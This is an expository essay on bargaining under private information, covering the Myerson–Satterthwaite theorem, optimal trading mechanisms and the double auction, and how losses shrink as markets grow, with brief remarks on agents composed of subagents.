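# How bargaining losses from private information shrink as traders multiply, and what this means for agents made of subagents

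## How private information makes two-party bargaining fail

The theory of bargaining under private information deals with parties who could gain from an agreement but who each know something the others do not. Its best-known result concerns one buyer and one seller. If each knows only what the good is worth to itself, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever trade would benefit both, unless it receives an outside subsidy. In a market with many buyers and many sellers, some beneficial trades are still missed, but the loss shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows. Economists worked out these results for people and firms trading goods, but the results also bear on whether bargaining among the parts of a group, or of a single agent, wastes less when there are many parts.

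A firm is a familiar example of a group whose parts bargain. When one division supplies another, the two need to agree on a price, and each knows more about its own side of the deal. *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* presents this "transfer price problem" as a natural reason to study structured bargaining.

Bargaining can also take place inside a composite agent, whose behaviour results from the interaction of its subagents. Subagents are parts with their own goals and possibly their own information. The essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. A committee of two behaves this way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and any change needs the consent of both. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*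 (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) formalises composite agents by representing each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and the composite as a weighted geometric average of those distributions. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected welfare is at least as high under the average as under its own distribution.

In both models, the joint decision uses the subagents' true preferences. Bargaining becomes a problem when subagents can misstate what they want or know, which requires that they hold information the others cannot inspect. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that this is true of language-model agents that each read a separate stretch of text. A composite agent made of such subagents might pass up changes that all of them would welcome.

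### A seller at $48 and a buyer at $52

A trader's private value is what a good is worth to that trader, known only to them. A seller's private value is also its cost, because the seller gives up that value by selling. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, illustrate the bargaining problem with a seller whose cost is $48 and a buyer whose value is $52. The gains from trade are the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, or $4. If everyone knows both figures, a mediator can set a take-it-or-leave-it price of $50, and each side gains $2.

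Now suppose each trader knows only its own figure. The buyer believes the seller's cost is between $25 and $55, so it may hold out for a price below $50, because many of the sellers it might face would accept less. The seller believes the buyer's value is between $45 and $75, so it may hold out for more. Holding out is rational for both, since a trader that conceded at once would give the other a disproportionate share of the expected gain. But if both hold out, they don't trade, and the $4 gain is lost.

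To find out whether a better procedure would save the deal, economists consider every possible procedure together. They define a mechanism as any set of rules that turns the traders' messages into an outcome, meaning whether the good changes hands and who pays what.

The mechanism should be ex post efficient, meaning that every unit ends up with those who value it most, given everyone's actual values. Here the $48 seller must sell to the $52 buyer, but must keep the good if the buyer's value turns out to be $46. The mechanism should also respect the participation constraint: each trader, knowing its own value, expects to do no worse by taking part than by refusing. The $48 seller must expect to do at least as well, on average over the buyers it might meet, as it would by keeping the good, though it may do worse against a particular buyer. Finally, the mechanism should be budget balanced,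 meaning that payments among the traders need no outside subsidy. A mediator who charged the buyer $49 and paid the seller $51 would leave both better off but lose $2.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each trader, in which no trader can expect to gain by switching strategies, given what it knows and the distribution of the others' values. In such an equilibrium, the seller might ask for somewhat more than its cost and the buyer might bid somewhat less than its value. A mechanism is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for every trader to report its true value. "Report your values and split the difference" is not incentive compatible. For example, if the seller truthfully reports $48, a buyer whose value is $52 pays $50 by reporting it truthfully but only $48.50 by reporting $49.

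Restricting attention to incentive compatible mechanisms loses no generality, a result economists call the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any haggling procedure, a mediator could ask both traders for their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. A trader who gained by lying to this mediator would also have gained by departing from its own strategy in the original procedure, which contradicts the assumption that the strategies were in equilibrium. So if no incentive compatible mechanism can achieve an outcome, no procedure of offers, counteroffers and deadlines can achieve it either.

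### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism for a buyer and a seller can be incentive compatible, meet the participation constraint, balance its budget and be ex post efficient all at once. The theorem assumes that the two values are statistically independent and that each has a positive probability density everywhere on some interval. The two intervals must overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. The traders must also be risk neutral, with utility equal to money plus the worth of the good if they hold it. The $48 seller and the $52 buyer meet these conditions (given suitable densities), because their ranges overlap from $45 to $55.

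*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives perhaps the clearest account of why the theorem holds. The account starts with a mechanism that ensures honest reports. When trade occurs, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost, $48 in the example, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value, $52. A trader's own report doesn't affect its price, only whether the trade happens. An honest report makes the trade happen exactly when it is profitable, so neither trader has a reason to lie. Each trader gains $4, but the trade creates only $4 in total, so the mediator must supply the other $4.

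Entry fees could recover some of the money. The mediator cannot tell in advance which traders stand to gain most, so each fee must be low enough that even the seller with the highest possible cost, or the buyer with the lowest possible value, will pay it. If every figure in the two ranges is equally likely, the expected gain from trade is about $20.19, which is also the mediator's expected shortfall before fees. A seller whose cost is $55 expects to gain about $6.67 from taking part, and so does a buyer whose value is $45. Fees therefore bring in at most about $13.33, leaving the mediator about $6.85 short.

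A different payment scheme would not be cheaper. The rule for who gets the good, together with incentive compatibility, determines each trader's expected payoff at every possible value, up to a constant. This is because a buyer who values the good at $53 can always pretend to value it at $52, so the mechanism must leave it enough extra gain to make honesty worthwhile, and the same applies at every step up the scale. Every efficient and incentive compatible mechanism thus gives traders the same expected payoffs as the one just described, apart from the size of the fees. Economists call the extra gains informational rents, and *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) uses this term to state the theorem that, under efficient trade, the two sides' rents together exceed the total gains from trade.

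Myerson and Satterthwaite also derived the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. Write F(t) for the probability that the seller's cost is at most t, and G(t) for the probability that the buyer's value is at most t. The subsidy is

∫ F(t) · (1 − G(t)) dt,

with the integral running from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. For the ranges above it comes to the same $6.85. The integral is positive whenever the two intervals overlap.

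Private information need not cause any loss if the ranges of possible costs and values do not overlap. If it is common knowledge that the seller's cost is below $50 and the buyer's value is above $50, the two can trade at $50 every time without reporting either number. The loss therefore comes from uncertainty about whether any gain from trade exists, as Ausubel and colleagues stress.

The condition on densities matters too. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2, with trade only if both agree, is efficient. Nobody has a value near the margin, where a trade would be barely worth making. The impossibility returns if even a little probability is spread over the whole of both intervals, from 1 to 4 for the seller and from 0 to 3 for the buyer.

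Other ways around the theorem drop one of its requirements. Myerson and Satterthwaite point to earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, whose mechanisms are incentive compatible and efficient and need no subsidy, but some traders expect to lose by taking part. A group that can compel its members to participate may therefore escape the theorem. This matters for composite agents because a subagent may not always be able to refuse. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) instead relaxes the assumption that utility is money plus the value of the good, and shows that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility functions respond only weakly to their private information.

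In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, players can reveal their private information on the condition that others commit to a suitable course of action, and can withhold it from anyone who deviates. All ex post efficient payoffs are then attainable in equilibrium. Ordinary buyers and sellers can rarely disclose information this way, because a buyer cannot prove what a good is worth to them.

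Giving the two sides more time does not solve the problem. Ausubel and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to bargaining that lasts weeks or months, as long as both sides discount the future at the same rate. A delayed trade is then worth the same as an immediate trade that happens with some probability below one. McAfee observes that haggling may end in agreement, but the delay uses up part of the gain. Strikes and drawn-out lawsuits seem to be examples.

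### How much two traders lose

The theorem proves that there is a loss but doesn't give its size, which depends on the distribution of the values. In the standard example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost half the time, and when it does, the average difference is 1/3, so the expected available gains are 1/6. The subsidy formula also gives 1/6, which means an outsider would have to put in as much money, on average, as the trade is worth. Charging the traders a fee can't reduce this amount, because a seller with cost 1 and a buyer with value 0 expect nothing from trade and would refuse to pay.

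Without the subsidy, some worthwhile trades must be given up. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out which ones using what economists now call virtual values. A trader's virtual value is its value adjusted for the gain it must keep to report truthfully. In the uniform case, the buyer's virtual value is 2v − 1, which is lower than v, and the seller's is 2c, which is higher than c. A mechanism can run without a subsidy only if (2v − 1) − 2c is at least zero on average over the trades that take place. This means that the real gain from those trades, v − c, must average at least 1/2.

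Under efficient trade, the average gain per trade is only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gains raises this average while losing the least total gain. If the mechanism drops all trades with v − c below a threshold x, the average gain on the rest is x + (1 − x)/3, which reaches the required 1/2 when x = 1/4. The best possible mechanism therefore trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, so the expected gains are 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with 0.167 under efficient trade.

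Relative inefficiency, the share of the expected available gains from trade that goes unrealised, is 15.6% here. Trade is worthwhile in 16 cases out of 32 but takes place in only 9, so the two parties miss nearly 44% of the deals worth making. The share of gains lost is smaller because the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

A broker who controls the trade and wants to earn as much as possible would make things worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a broker allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. By the same arithmetic, that leaves expected gains of 1/12, half of what is available.

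A very simple bargaining game reaches the 9/64. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed it in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's offer, they trade at the midpoint; otherwise the seller keeps the good. In the uniform case there is an equilibrium in which

- the seller offers (2/3)c + 1/4, and
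- the buyer bids (2/3)v + 1/12.

A seller with cost 0.30 thus offers 0.45. A buyer with value 0.60 bids about 0.48, so they trade. A buyer with value 0.50 bids about 0.42, so they do not trade, although trading would have given them a combined gain of 0.20. In general, the two parties trade exactly when v − c is at least 1/4.

The reasoning behind these formulas also explains what happens in larger markets. If the seller uses the strategy above, its offers are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. When a buyer with value v raises its bid b slightly, it gains trades with sellers whose offers were just above b, each worth v − b to it. But it also pays half the increase on every trade it would have made anyway, with sellers whose offers lay between 1/4 and b. The two effects cancel when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = (2/3)v + 1/12. The gap between a trader's true value and its bid or offer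 is its misreport. A buyer with value 1 bids only 3/4, a misreport of 1/4. Traders with the most to gain misreport the most, because they are the most likely to trade and so benefit most often from a better price.

This equilibrium is one of very many. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two uncountable families of them for the uniform case, one with smooth strategies and one with strategies that move in steps, and they differ in efficiency. The rules of the game alone therefore do not ensure that two bargainers lose only 15.6%.

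The equilibrium also depends on the traders' willingness to give up a known gain. With probability 7/32, both sides can tell from the sealed prices that a trade would benefit them both, but the rules forbid it. Real bargainers would be tempted to reopen the negotiation, and if they expect to do so, their original bids are no longer best replies. Ausubel and colleagues report this as a standing criticism of such one-shot rules.

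The share of the gains lost can differ from 15.6%. Using exponential distributions, McAfee found that private information tends to destroy a large share of the gains when there is little to gain, and a small share when there is a lot.

### A trader in a crowd

The buyer in the sealed-price game bids below its true value because its bid affects the price. This incentive weakens as traders are added. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit offers, and one price that clears the market is set from them. With hundreds of traders on each side, the price depends on the few bids and offers closest to the margin, and a given buyer's bid is rarely among them. Lowering the bid by a cent almost never lowers the price, but it does carry a small risk of losing the good to a rival who bids slightly more. Gresik and Satterthwaite observe that in the limit of a very large market, no trader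 affects the price, each reveals its true value, and the outcome is efficient.

Economists held this intuition well before anyone proved how fast the loss falls, and that speed matters for groups of five or ten. Under assumptions much like Myerson and Satterthwaite's, the main theorem, as Ausubel and colleagues summarize it, is that the loss shrinks with the square of the number of traders. This rate describes large markets and doesn't show how much a market of four or six people loses, so Gresik and Satterthwaite also computed the losses for small markets directly. Experiments test whether people bid as the equilibrium requires. In the eight two-party experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large portion of the gains, and their bids were broadly consistent with the linear strategies above.

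So far, claims about composite agents rest mostly on an analogy between subagents and traders. The analogy holds only to the extent that subagents have independent private values, can refuse a deal, and have something that works like money to pay each other with.

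## Theorems on the best possible trading mechanism

Gresik and Satterthwaite asked how small the loss can be in a market of a given size if the traders may use any mechanism, and how fast this smallest loss falls as the market grows. Myerson and Satterthwaite had already found the best mechanism for one buyer and one seller. For large economies, Roberts and Postlewaite had shown in 1976 that a trader has almost nothing to gain by misstating its preferences. But their model contained no private information, as Gresik and Satterthwaite point out, and it did not show how fast the incentive to misreport disappears.

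### A market that grows on both sides

The market has τM₀ buyers and τN₀ sellers, so the ratio of buyers to sellers stays the same as τ grows. If M₀ and N₀ are both 1, τ is m, the number of traders on each side. Each seller owns one unit and each buyer wants one. Every seller's cost comes from a distribution F and every buyer's value from a distribution G, both on the same interval, and all the draws are independent. As in the two-party case, everyone knows F and G, and the traders are risk neutral.

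A mechanism collects a report from every trader, then sets each trader's probability of ending up with a unit and the payment it makes or receives. As in the two-party theorem, payments must sum to zero, traders must be willing to participate, and honest reporting must be an equilibrium, but the mechanism need not be efficient. A trader's payment need not depend on whether it trades, so a buyer might pay without getting the good. Gresik and Satterthwaite would have preferred to charge only those who trade, but they did not identify the conditions that make this possible.

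They looked for the mechanism of this kind with the highest expected gains from trade, weighting every trader's gains equally. Expected gains amount to the average over many rounds of the market, with new values in each round.

Their first theorem makes the search manageable by taking the payments out of it. Suppose someone proposes a rule for who gets the units. Payments that make the rule workable exist if and only if

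- a buyer with a higher value is never less likely to get a unit, and a seller with a higher cost is never less likely to keep one, and
- the virtual values of the buyers who trade, minus those of the sellers who trade, add up to at least zero on average.

The second condition generalises the one that Myerson and Satterthwaite used for two traders. The general formula for virtual values comes from the traders' informational rents. If the mechanism becomes slightly more likely to give a unit to buyers who value it at v, it must leave a larger rent to every buyer with a higher value. A share 1 − G(v) of buyers have higher values, and the density of buyers at v is g(v). The extra rent per unit given to buyers at v is therefore (1 − G(v))/g(v), and a buyer's virtual value is v minus this amount. By the same reasoning, a seller's virtual value is c + F(c)/f(c), where f is the density of costs.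 The condition requires the trades to create enough value to cover the rents that traders must receive to report honestly.

### Ranking traders by adjusted values

A mechanism that ignored this budget condition would give the units to the traders with the highest true values, which is ex post efficient. A mechanism that cared only about the budget would use virtual values instead. The best feasible mechanism lies in between. Gresik and Satterthwaite scale the adjustment by a number α between 0 and 1:

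- a buyer's adjusted value is v − α · (1 − G(v))/g(v), and
- a seller's adjusted value is c + α · F(c)/f(c).

If there are N units, the mechanism gives them to the N traders with the highest adjusted values. With α = 0 the outcome is efficient, but the budget does not balance. As α rises, the mechanism gives up more of the trades that are barely worth making. The mechanism with the smallest α that satisfies the budget condition, α*, has the highest expected gains of any feasible mechanism. The proof requires F and G to be smooth. It also requires virtual values to rise with true values, since otherwise a buyer with a lower value could rank above one with a higher value, which would violate the theorem's first condition.

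The adjustment takes this form because the mechanism maximises gains under a budget constraint. The standard method scores each trade by its gain plus λ times its contribution to the budget, where λ is the increase in expected gains per dollar of a small outside subsidy. Dividing the score by 1 + λ gives the formulas above, with α = λ/(1 + λ). In the uniform case with two traders, α* is 1/3, so λ is 1/2 and a small subsidy would add 50 cents to expected gains per dollar. With twelve buyers and twelve sellers, it would add about 4 cents.

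In the uniform case with two buyers and two sellers, α* is 0.2256. Suppose the buyers' values are 0.90 and 0.60, and the sellers' costs are 0.20 and 0.50. The buyers' adjusted values are then 0.88 and 0.51, and the sellers' are 0.25 and 0.61. The two units go to the traders with the highest adjusted values, the first buyer and the second seller, so the only trade is between the seller with cost 0.20 and the buyer with value 0.90. This trade realises gains of 0.70, whereas an efficient mechanism would give both units to the buyers and realise 0.80.

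### Losses in markets of 2 to 24 traders

The second trade fell through because its gain, 0.10, was too small. In the uniform case, the last buyer and the last seller in line trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by more than α*/(1 + α*), which Gresik and Satterthwaite call a wedge. The wedge is 1/4 for one buyer and one seller, the same threshold Myerson and Satterthwaite found, and 0.184 for two of each.

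Gresik and Satterthwaite computed α* and the expected gains for eight market sizes. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) reprints the gains for markets with two or more traders on each side, including 0.37746 for two. The last column below follows from the budget condition, which in the uniform case requires gains to average exactly 1/2 per trade. The expected number of trades is therefore twice the realised gains, compared with an average of m/2 under an efficient mechanism.

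| Traders on each side | α* | Wedge | Available gains | Realised gains | Gains lost | Trades lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.2500 | 0.1667 | 0.1406 | 15.6% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.2256 | 0.1841 | 0.4000 | 0.3775 | 5.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1603 | 0.1382 | 0.6429 | 0.6257 | 2.7% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.1225 | 0.1091 | 0.8889 | 0.8753 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.0827 | 0.0764 | 1.3846 | 1.3751 | 0.7% | 8% |
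| 8 | 0.0622 | 0.0586 | 1.8824 | 1.8750 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.0499 | 0.0475 | 2.3810 | 2.3750 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 12 | 0.0416 | 0.0399 | 2.8800 | 2.8750 | 0.17% | 4% |

The first few added traders bring most of the improvement. Adding a second buyer and a second seller removes almost two thirds of the relative inefficiency, and with six on each side, less than 1% of the possible gains are lost. The share of trades lost falls much more slowly. With 24 traders, about one worthwhile trade in 24 still doesn't happen, but these trades are worth so little that losing them barely reduces the total gains.

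Larger markets also benefit traders for a reason unrelated to private information, which is that buyers with high values are more likely to find sellers with low costs. The gains available per buyer–seller pair rise from 0.167 with one trader on each side to 0.240 with twelve. Realised gains per pair rise from 0.141 to 0.240 over the same range, so about three quarters of the improvement comes from better matching and the rest from the smaller loss to strategic behaviour. Relative inefficiency leaves out the benefit of better matching, because it compares each market's realised gains with the gains available in that same market.

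### Why a larger market needs a smaller wedge

The wedge covers the mediator's shortfall, so its size depends on how that shortfall grows with the market. In the two-party case, a mediator could ensure honesty by charging the buyer the seller's cost and paying the seller the buyer's value. With more traders, a buyer who trades pays the highest value among traders left without a unit, and a seller who trades receives the lowest value among those left with one. A trader's own report still has no effect on its price, but the mediator now loses only the gap between these two neighbouring values on each trade.

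With 2m values scattered evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbouring values is 1/(2m + 1). An efficient market makes m/2 trades on average, so the expected shortfall is m/(4m + 2). This is 1/6 for one buyer and one seller, as before, and it never exceeds 1/4, while the gains from trade grow roughly in proportion to m. The subsidy needed for full efficiency is exactly 1/m of the available gains, which is all of them with one pair of traders, half with two pairs, and a twelfth with twelve.

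A wedge lets the mediator cover the shortfall by charging buyers more than it pays sellers. In a large market, a wedge of w brings in about w on each of roughly m/2 trades, or mw/2 in total. To raise 1/4, w must be about 1/(2m). This agrees with the values Gresik and Satterthwaite computed, such as 1/α* = 24.04 for twelve traders a side.

The same calculation gives the loss caused by the wedge. The wedge prevents about mw/2 trades, which is a quarter of a trade per round in a market of any size. Each would have gained between 0 and w, or 1/(4m) on average, so the expected loss is about 1/(16m). Dividing by the available gains of about m/4 gives a relative inefficiency of roughly 1/(4m²). For six traders a side, this matches the computed 0.69%, and even for two a side it gives 6.3%, compared with an actual 5.6%. The relative inefficiency shrinks with the square of m because a larger market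 misses a smaller share of its trades and each missed trade is worth less.

### The general theorems

This arithmetic relies on uniform distributions, but Gresik and Satterthwaite proved a similar result for any distributions that meet the conditions above. They first showed that every positive α satisfies the budget condition once the market is large enough. In a very large market, almost all buyers with values above some cutoff trade, and so do almost all sellers with costs below another cutoff. If α is positive, the buyers' cutoff is higher than the sellers', and the difference brings in money on every trade. If α is zero, both cutoffs equal the competitive price, at which supply would equal demand with infinitely many traders, and the budget condition holds exactly in the limit.

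Two further theorems give the rate. Theorem 5 bounds α*, which for large τ is at most of order √(ln τ)/τ. Theorem 6, the main result, bounds the relative inefficiency of the best mechanism:

relative inefficiency ≤ K · (ln τ)/τ² for all large τ,

where K is a constant that depends on F and G. The logarithm makes little practical difference. Going from τ = 10 to τ = 1,000 triples ln τ but multiplies τ² by 10,000.

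To prove the first bound, Gresik and Satterthwaite considered a single buyer, who gets a unit if its adjusted value exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is the adjusted value at a fixed rank among all the other traders. In a large market it is nearly normally distributed, with a variance of order 1/τ. They then expanded the budget condition around the competitive price, which left two small errors for α* to offset. One comes from the variance of the cutoff and is of order 1/τ. The other is the distance between the average cutoff and the competitive price, for which they could prove only a bound of order √(ln τ)/τ. This is larger than 1/τ, so it determines the bound on α*.

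The second bound follows from the first. When α rises slightly above zero, the first trades to disappear are those with no gain, so the loss grows only with the square of α. The total loss is of order τα² and the available gains are of order τ, so the relative inefficiency is of order α². Squaring the first bound, √(ln τ)/τ, gives the second, (ln τ)/τ².

The logarithm therefore enters only through the bound on the average cutoff. Statisticians already had a bound of 1/τ for a sample drawn from one distribution, but it does not apply here because the adjusted values of buyers and sellers follow different distributions. The sample each trader faces also excludes that trader, so its mix of buyers and sellers shifts slightly as the market grows. Gresik and Satterthwaite had to prove their own version of the bound and could not make it as tight. They conjectured that the logarithm could be removed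 from both theorems, since their computed figures for the uniform case seemed to follow 1/τ and 1/τ².

Later work confirmed these conjectures. Satterthwaite and Williams note that their O(1/m) bound on misreports in one kind of auction confirms the conjecture about the wedge. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) showed that the inefficiency of a double auction is O(1/m²). The best possible mechanism does at least as well as any auction that meets the same constraints, so this bound applies to it too.

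These results all give upper limits on the loss. *Asymptotically Optimal Market Mechanisms* (Tatur 2001) proves a lower limit by showing that no budget-balanced mechanism can make the absolute loss fall faster than a constant divided by m. Since the available gains grow in proportion to m, the relative loss cannot fall faster than 1/m².

Tatur (2005), in *On the Trade off Between Deficit and Inefficiency and the Double Auction*, then found the exact limit. If the mechanism must run a fixed surplus or may run a fixed deficit, m times the smallest possible absolute loss approaches a constant that is essentially a quadratic function of the surplus or deficit. The uniform case shows why the function is quadratic. If an outsider contributes a subsidy of s, the wedge has to raise only 1/4 − s, and the loss becomes about (1/4 − s)²/m. A total subsidy of 1/4, half the gain from one average trade,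 would make a market of a thousand traders fully efficient.

### What the optimum is good for

No other voluntary, self-financing procedure can beat the best mechanism's expected gains for the same traders and distributions, so a simple trading rule can be judged against those gains instead of against every alternative. Gresik and Satterthwaite used this benchmark to assess trade at a fixed price, whose relative inefficiency falls only with the square root of market size. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams compared the double auction with the best mechanism for two, four and eight traders on each side and for various distributions, and found that the auction lost at most marginally more.

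A serious practical drawback of the optimal mechanism is that its rules depend on F and G. Take a buyer with a value of 0.60. If buyers' values are uniform, the adjustment before scaling by α is 0.40. If high values are more common, with G(v) = v², it is 0.53. The same reports can therefore lead to different trades, depending on what the designer believes about the traders. The payments also depend on those beliefs, so a designer with mistaken beliefs cannot count on honest reports. Gresik and Satterthwaite remark that no observed trading institution changes its rules this way and that it is hard even to imagine one that would. Traders' expectations about each other can't be observed, and real markets keep their rules fixed while those expectations change. The theorem establishes how small a market's losses can be, without showing that any usable set of rules keeps them that small.

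Gresik and Satterthwaite stress that their model is also narrow. Their method requires risk-neutral traders, because total gains then depend only on who ends up with the goods. If traders dislike risk, payments also affect welfare and the simple budget condition no longer applies. Gresik and Satterthwaite left open whether their rate still holds in that case. They cite John Ledyard, who showed in a somewhat different model that choosing suitable utility functions can produce almost any equilibrium behaviour among a fixed set of agents. His result is a reason for caution more than a counterexample, because it does not cover a growing set of agents.

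Independence is also a strong assumption. In many markets, values are correlated, so a trader can infer something about others' values from its own, and the theorem does not cover these cases. However, Gresik found in separate work that correlation can make efficient trade possible between one buyer and one seller whose values come from a discrete set.

Even within the model, the size of the loss in a particular market depends on K, which depends on the distributions. In a large market, the number of traders with values near the competitive price matters most. If such values are half as common, the gaps between neighbouring values there are twice as wide, and both the wedge and the absolute loss roughly double. The market also has to be larger before the approximation holds. Gresik and Satterthwaite took their uniform example as encouraging evidence that the rate is a good guide for small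 markets, but cautioned that other distributions might behave differently.

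## Theorems on a trading rule in actual use: the double auction

The rules of a real market refer only to bids and offers, unlike those of the best possible mechanism. A common example is the call market, where traders submit bids and offers until a set closing time and then trade at a single price that clears the market. Most stock and futures markets open with a call market (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, *Price Discovery Using a Double Auction*, 2015), and some national treasuries sell their bills through one. The double auction is a simple model of these markets. Its traders misstate their values and so miss some worthwhile trades, but as the number of traders grows, the losses fall at the same rate as under the best possible mechanism.

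### How the auction sets its price

Suppose m buyers each want one unit and m sellers each own one. The auctioneer sorts all 2m bids and offers from lowest to highest and draws a line through the middle. Buyers above the line get a unit, and sellers above the line keep theirs. If t buyers are above the line, then m − t sellers are above it too, which leaves t sellers below it to supply the t buyers. Any price between the figures just above and just below the line therefore clears the market.

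The k-double auction picks one price from this range, using a number k between 0 and 1 that the rules fix in advance:

price = (1 − k) · L + k · H,

where L is the mth lowest of all the bids and offers and H is the (m+1)th lowest. Suppose two buyers bid 0.9 and 0.5 and two sellers offer 0.3 and 0.4. In order, the figures are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, so L is 0.4 and H is 0.5. The price is 0.4 if k is 0, 0.45 if k is 1/2, and 0.5 if k is 1. With one buyer, one seller and k = 1/2, the auction is the sealed-price game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed.

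Satterthwaite and Williams studied the case k = 1, which they call the buyer's bid double auction. Its price is H, the highest price that clears the market. A buyer trades if it bid at least this price, and a seller trades if it offered strictly less. The name comes from the two-party case, where the buyer's bid is the price whenever the two trade. In a larger market, the offer of a seller who keeps its unit can also set the price.

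### Why only the buyers misreport

In the buyer's bid auction, a seller who sells never sets the price, because it sells only if its offer is below the price. Take the seller with a cost of 0.4 in the example, where the price is 0.5. If it offers 0.45, it still sells at 0.5. If it offers 0.55, that offer becomes the (m+1)th lowest figure and hence the price, but the seller no longer sells and misses a gain of 0.1. Offering less than 0.4 would not raise the price either, and in other cases it could make the seller sell below cost. A truthful offer is therefore what economists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other offer, whatever the other traders do.

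Buyers are in a different position, because the lowest successful bid can set the price. In the example, the buyer with a value of 0.5 sets the price at 0.5 and gains nothing. If it had bid 0.42, it would have paid 0.42 and gained 0.08. If it had bid 0.39, it would have been below the seller's 0.4 and bought nothing. The buyer cannot see the other figures when it bids, so it has to weigh a lower price against the risk of missing a unit.

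### How far a buyer shades its bid

Satterthwaite and Williams give a short calculation of how this trade-off changes with market size. It assumes that the buyer believes everyone else reports truthfully, which is not quite true in equilibrium.

A buyer with value v faces 2m − 1 other bids and offers. Let x be the mth lowest of these, and y the next one up. The buyer's bid b has three possible results:

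- if b is below x, the buyer gets nothing;
- if b is between x and y, the buyer gets a unit and pays b;
- if b is above y, the buyer gets a unit and pays y.

Now suppose the buyer raises its bid by a very small amount Δ. If x was just above b, within Δ of it, the buyer gets a unit that it would otherwise have missed and gains v − b. If b was already between x and y, the buyer merely pays Δ more. Let g(b) be the probability density of x at b, and let M be the probability that b lies between x and y. The expected benefit of the higher bid is g(b) · Δ · (v − b) and the expected cost is M · Δ. At the best bid the two are equal:

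(v − b) · g(b) = M.

Both probabilities come from counting traders. Suppose that all values and costs come from one distribution F with density f. The bid lies between x and y if exactly m of the 2m − 1 other figures are below b, so

M = C(2m − 1, m) · F(b)ᵐ · (1 − F(b))ᵐ⁻¹,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For x to be at b, one of the 2m − 1 figures must be there and exactly m − 1 of the remaining 2m − 2 must be lower, so

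g(b) = (2m − 1) · f(b) · C(2m − 2, m − 1) · F(b)ᵐ⁻¹ · (1 − F(b))ᵐ⁻¹.

Almost everything cancels when M is divided by g(b), which leaves

v − b = F(b) / (m · f(b)).

The right-hand side is roughly the distance between neighbouring figures just below b. For example, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, m figures below b are about b/m apart, and F(b)/(m · f(b)) is exactly b/m. A buyer can profitably shade its bid by about the distance to its nearest competitor's figure, which shrinks as the market grows.

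This is because shading becomes less profitable and more likely to lose the buyer a trade as the number of traders grows. For a buyer near the middle of the range, with two traders on each side and uniform values, a bid of 0.5 has a 37.5% chance of setting the price, and raising it by a cent adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of getting a unit. With twelve on each side, the bid has only a 16% chance of setting the price, and the extra cent adds about 3.9 points.

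We can find the best bid for a buyer with a value of 0.5 in the market of four by trying a few. At 0.40, an extra cent brings an expected benefit of 0.0014 and an expected cost of 0.0029, so the bid is too high. At 0.30, the benefit is 0.0025 and the cost 0.0019, so the bid is too low. The two balance at 0.333. If the others are truthful, that bid earns the buyer 0.046 on average, compared with 0.016 for a truthful bid, so bidding truthfully in such a small market would cost this buyer two thirds of its expected profit.

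For uniform values in general, v − b = b/m gives

b = m · v / (m + 1).

Satterthwaite and Williams show that this bid is also an exact equilibrium. If the other buyers shade by the same fraction, their bids are spread evenly between 0 and m/(m + 1). The ratio of F to f at b is then still b, as it was for truthful bids, so the best reply does not change. Buyers bid two thirds of their value with two traders on each side, and 92% of it with twelve.

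### One lost trade

In the example with buyers at 0.9 and 0.5 and sellers at 0.3 and 0.4, the equilibrium bids are 0.6 and 0.333. The bids and offers in order are now 0.3, 0.333, 0.4 and 0.6, so the price is 0.4. The first buyer bids more than this and the first seller offers less, so they trade, for a gain of 0.6. The second buyer and second seller do not trade, which loses a gain of 0.1, so the market realises 0.6 of a possible 0.7.

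Compared with truthful bidding, where the price was 0.5, the buyer at 0.9 gains 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the seller at 0.3 gains 0.1 instead of 0.2. The seller at 0.4 gains nothing instead of 0.1. The buyer at 0.5, whose low bid caused the missed trade, gains nothing in either case, since a truthful bid would have set the price at its own value. Shading therefore transfers 0.1 from the seller at 0.3 to the buyer at 0.9 and reduces the total gains from trade by 0.1.

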